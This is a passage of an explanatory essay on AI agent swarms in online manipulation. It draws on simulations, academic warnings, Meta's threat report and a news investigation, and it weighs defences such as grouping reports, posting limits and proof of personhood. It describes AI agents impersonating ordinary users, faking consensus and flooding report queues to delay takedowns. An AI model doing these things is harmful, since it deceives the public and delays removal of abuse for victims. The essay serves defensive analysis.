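*Quantifying the Vulnerabilities of the Online Public Square to Adversarial Manipulation Tactics* (Truong, Lou and colleagues, 2024) simulates attacks on a social network, using a model similar to the one in Truong's later study of takedown delays. In the model, an attacker controls fake accounts that post low-quality material, and can try to win more real followers, make the posts more appealing or post more often.

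Attackers did the most harm by winning followers for their fake accounts. Flooding made the harm worse, but its effect depended on those accounts having an audience. Surprisingly, targeting influential users did less damage than spreading efforts across the network.

To see why followers matter, suppose you follow 100 accounts that each post five times a day, and two of them are agents. The agents supply 2 percent of your feed. If they start posting 50 times a day each, their share rises to 17 percent. But an agent you don't follow can post 5,000 times a day without changing your feed, unless somebody you follow shares one of its posts.

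A post can appear under a tag or in search results even if the account behind it has no followers, so the simulation probably understates how much agents could affect search results for a person's name. It also measures the quality of what people see, which is better suited to studying disinformation than abuse.

### Warnings about AI swarms

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn of something more capable than a crowd of bots. A malicious swarm, in their definition, is a set of AI-controlled agents that keep their identities and memories over time, work towards shared goals while varying what they write, adapt as people respond, need little human oversight and can operate on several platforms. (*Science* published the paper in 2026.)

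Their main fear is that a swarm of AI agents could fake a consensus. People judge what is normal partly by what others seem to think, and a thousand agents with different voices could make a fringe opinion look popular. Swarms could also harass a journalist around the clock, or fill the web with text for other AI models to learn from, as the Pravda network seems to do.

Schroeder and colleagues describe these forecasts as conditional. They also note that in 2016, one percent of Twitter users saw 70 percent of the content from Russia's Internet Research Agency, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this partly to the limits of human labour, which AI could remove. But cheaper labour doesn't give audiences more attention. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign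 influence campaigns but leaves open whether they change public opinion.

### What investigators have found so far

Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) is the best record from a platform. Every covert influence network it describes used generative AI, if only for profile photos. One commercial operation based in Israel had 1,044 Instagram accounts and 215 Facebook accounts, including clusters of automated accounts that used AI to write relevant comments and make its main accounts look popular. In a separate suspected fraud case, Meta found about 575,000 accounts mass-produced in Pakistan. Most were dormant, and Meta thinks the owners were probably storing them for later use.

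Meta reports that it had not yet seen attackers use agents "extensively at scale" and that it can still detect AI-run networks from their behaviour and technical traces. That is encouraging, but the report would not include any network that behaved convincingly enough to escape detection.

*Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), a New York Times investigation published in September, described campaigns that went beyond automated comments. According to US officials and security researchers, groups in Iran, China and Israel had used hundreds of agents to open accounts, post and coordinate messages. The campaigns were crude, but the officials said this was one of the first times that agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign.

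Iran's agents posed as ordinary Americans and gained nearly 80,000 followers, some of whom may also have been fake, according to *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026), a summary of the investigation. One of the Israeli campaigns belonged to IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company that says it was doing defensive research. According to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT*, IntelEye's co-founder told the Times that the company bought 10,000 accounts for its agents, but only about 1,000 worked. The co-founder also said the agents' comments had little success. If only one account in ten works, each working account costs ten times the advertised price.

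A large number of bots is not evidence of a swarm of AI agents, because the bots may just be following a script. *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm* (Moon, 2026) reports that X announced in August that it had found 200,000 inauthentic Chinese accounts, about 200 of which focused on attacking AI data centres.

*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a four-level scale for telling such cases apart. The known cases fit it roughly as follows.

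| Level | What the system does | Known cases by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted content | People use AI to write, translate or vary messages | Routine |
| Coordinated synthetic personas | People direct many accounts with separate identities | Several, including a Russian network with AI-made photos, videos and biographies |
| Adaptive campaigns | Agents respond to engagement and coordinate with less supervision | Possibly the Iranian and IntelEye campaigns, though it is unclear how much their agents adapted |
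| Goal-revising swarms | Agents also change their own intermediate goals and reassign tasks | None |

Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues wrote in October, after the Times investigation, that they still saw no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms operating at scale. They expect mixed operations to come first, in which people supply local knowledge and trusted accounts while AI supplies volume. That seems likely, given how many of IntelEye's accounts failed.

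None of these campaigns appears to have tried to bury a tag or spread sexual images. But a crude campaign may be enough for an abuser. Unlike agents trying to influence an election, agents posting fake nudes of a woman don't have to be believed, as long as people see the images.

### How a flood of reports delays removal

Meta uses the term "mass reporting" for coordinated abuse of its reporting system to get accounts or posts wrongly taken down. Agents could do this on a much larger scale, which would also harm victims who have nothing to do with the dispute.

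Suppose a platform's reviewers clear 1,000 reports an hour and normally receive 900. Then agents begin adding false ones. If λ reports arrive each hour and reviewers clear μ, somebody who files a report t hours into the flood has to wait

(λ − μ)t / μ hours.

| Reports arriving per hour | Backlog after 48 hours | Wait for a report filed then | When the wait reaches 48 hours | Time to clear that backlog if the flood stops after 48 hours |
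|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 9,600 | 9.6 hours | Day 10 | 4 days |
| 3,000 | 96,000 | 96 hours | Day 1 | 40 days |

At 3,000 reports an hour, a woman who reports a fake nude just over a day after the flood begins will wait longer than the 48 hours American law allows. If her image has a half-life of six hours and she reports it as soon as it goes up, removal after 9.6 hours still prevents a third of the views, but removal after 96 hours prevents almost none. The last column may be the most worrying, because two days of false reports could slow removals for more than a month.

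The platform could clear the backlog by granting requests without reading them, but then the people behind the false reports would get what they wanted.

Platforms can also automate their review of reports. MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) reports that Meta plans to shift more of its human review work to large language models by the end of 2026. In the example, AI reviewers that cleared 5,000 reports an hour would eliminate the queue. But 2,100 of the 3,000 reports arriving each hour are false, and if the AI wrongly accepted 2 percent of those, it would remove about 1,000 lawful posts a day. Faster review therefore makes quick appeals more important, but agents can flood the appeals process too.

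An easier improvement is to group reports about the same picture. If 3,000 reports concern only 800 pictures, the reviewers can keep up. A thousand complaints about one post would no longer take a thousand times as long to review as a single complaint, so an attacker would have to spread false reports over many posts to overwhelm the reviewers.

### Could agents flood on a victim's behalf?

Agents could also do the flooding for a woman who has no fans to do it. If 1,000 automated accounts each posted every ten minutes, they would publish 100,000 posts in less than 17 hours, which would take one volunteer 33 working weeks.

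The platform would probably delete them, because spam rules prohibit using a thousand accounts that pretend to be different people to post under one name. Meta takes down networks of fake accounts for their deceptive behaviour, whatever they post, so a good cause wouldn't protect them. The woman might lose her own account while the fake stayed up.

If the flood survived, it would bury her own statement about the fake, along with posts by or about anyone who shares her name. It would also need more photos than she has, since nobody has 100,000 different photos of herself and repeated photos are easy to filter out. Agents could generate new ones, but that would give strangers thousands more synthetic images of her to save and alter. Unrelated pictures, such as clouds, would avoid that problem.

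The abuser can use agents too, and would have the easier job, because in the earlier example each new fake took 200 harmless posts to offset. If both sides increased their output tenfold, the share of abusive results would stay the same, but there would be 5,000 fakes of her to find and remove instead of 500.

Schroeder and colleagues argue that benevolent swarms can't simply cancel out malicious ones, because platforms tend to reward outrage and fear, and because people with good intentions shouldn't impersonate or deceive others. They accept that defensive agents could post clearly labelled corrections, but only under independent oversight and where somebody has verified the manipulation. They also insist on "precision over volume", since an indiscriminate flood of helpful posts could drown out people as thoroughly as a hostile one.

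Counter-flooding fits those conditions poorly. Anyone looking for the fake can filter out agents' posts that carry labels, and a flood without labels is deceptive. Labelled corrections make much more sense for false news. On the night of the Lancaster earthquake, one post from an official account with a current photo of the bridge would have been more useful than 10,000 posts from agents.

An automated flood would make most sense on a page like Bianca Devins's, where conditions already suited flooding. A few agents could have posted pictures of clouds all night, so that teenagers didn't have to watch the page. But the agents would have needed Instagram's permission, and a platform willing to give it could instead hide the tagged photos itself, which would protect more people with less effort.

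### Agents that find copies and file notices

Agents would be more useful for the searching that victims now do themselves. With a woman's permission, an agent could check search engines and known abuse sites every hour, compare what it found with the images she had reported, draft takedown notices and record who replied. She would see the pictures less often, and the agent might find a copy within an hour of it being posted instead of weeks later.

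Her agent also has to produce far less than in a flood, because each new copy calls for one notice instead of 200 harmless posts. If the abuser posts ten times as many copies, her agent files ten times as many notices.

This would not work on sites that ignore all requests, or in private groups, which an agent can't see inside. Finding newly generated fakes may require face recognition, which could match the wrong woman. The company running the agent would also hold sensitive pictures. Thousands of such agents would add to the platforms' queues, especially if several filed notices about the same post.

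Someone with a grudge could use the same software to file false notices like those that X accepted in the Michigan audit. The person shown, or somebody she has authorised, should therefore approve each batch of notices, and platforms should slow down or suspend senders whose notices are repeatedly found to be false. A platform could also give agents a separate channel that detects duplicates, so that people who report by hand don't wait behind automated notices.

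Researchers could test an agent the way the Michigan team tested X. They could post images of invented people on cooperating sites and measure how many copies the agent finds, how long it takes and how often it reports the wrong picture.

### Labels for AI-made images

A provenance label tells viewers where a picture came from, for instance that an AI model generated it. People increasingly need this help. Epoch AI reports that American adults correctly identified images from early versions of Midjourney, an image generator, about 71 percent of the time. For models released since 2025, the figure was 54 percent, barely better than guessing.

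Labels could therefore help with false news, but only if most legitimate tools and cameras add them. Somebody making a fake with a downloaded model can leave the label off, so an unlabelled picture may still be AI-made. For a fake nude, a label could at least make automated moderation quicker, because a platform that knows a picture of a real person is synthetic can hold it for review before anyone sees it.

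### Posting limits and proof of being human

Posting limits make floods more expensive by forcing the attacker to use more accounts. If each account can post ten times a day under a given name, a flood of 100,000 posts in one day needs 10,000 accounts. At IntelEye's success rate, the attacker would have to buy about 100,000 accounts. But the owner of the 575,000 accounts in Pakistan might already have enough.

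The same limit would have stopped Taylor, the tag cleaner, after about eight minutes. A platform could set a looser limit for long-established accounts, but this would give attackers another reason to hold accounts in reserve until they look established. Limits work better against individual repeat offenders, such as the nine Grok users, as long as they can't easily return under new names.

Platforms could also require proof that a person is behind each account. Schroeder and colleagues consider stronger identity checks among the most promising ways to make mass manipulation expensive, but they list serious drawbacks. Millions of people have no official identification, collecting biometric data threatens privacy, and criminals can hijack verified accounts. Dissidents and whistleblowers may be in danger if a platform knows who they are. Many NCII victims have similar reasons to hide from a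 former partner.

Their proposed compromise lets a person prove once that they are human and then post anonymously, with occasional checks to catch hijacked accounts. They also suggest a symbolic subscription fee. At a dollar an account, the Pakistani stockpile would have cost $575,000, which might deter a fraudster but probably not a government.

Neither a fee nor proof of being human prevents abuse by real people. Fontana and colleagues found their 1,526 cases after X had restricted Grok's image tools to paying subscribers. Proof of being human would also do little against the campaigns that Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues expect, in which real people lend their accounts and AI writes the posts.
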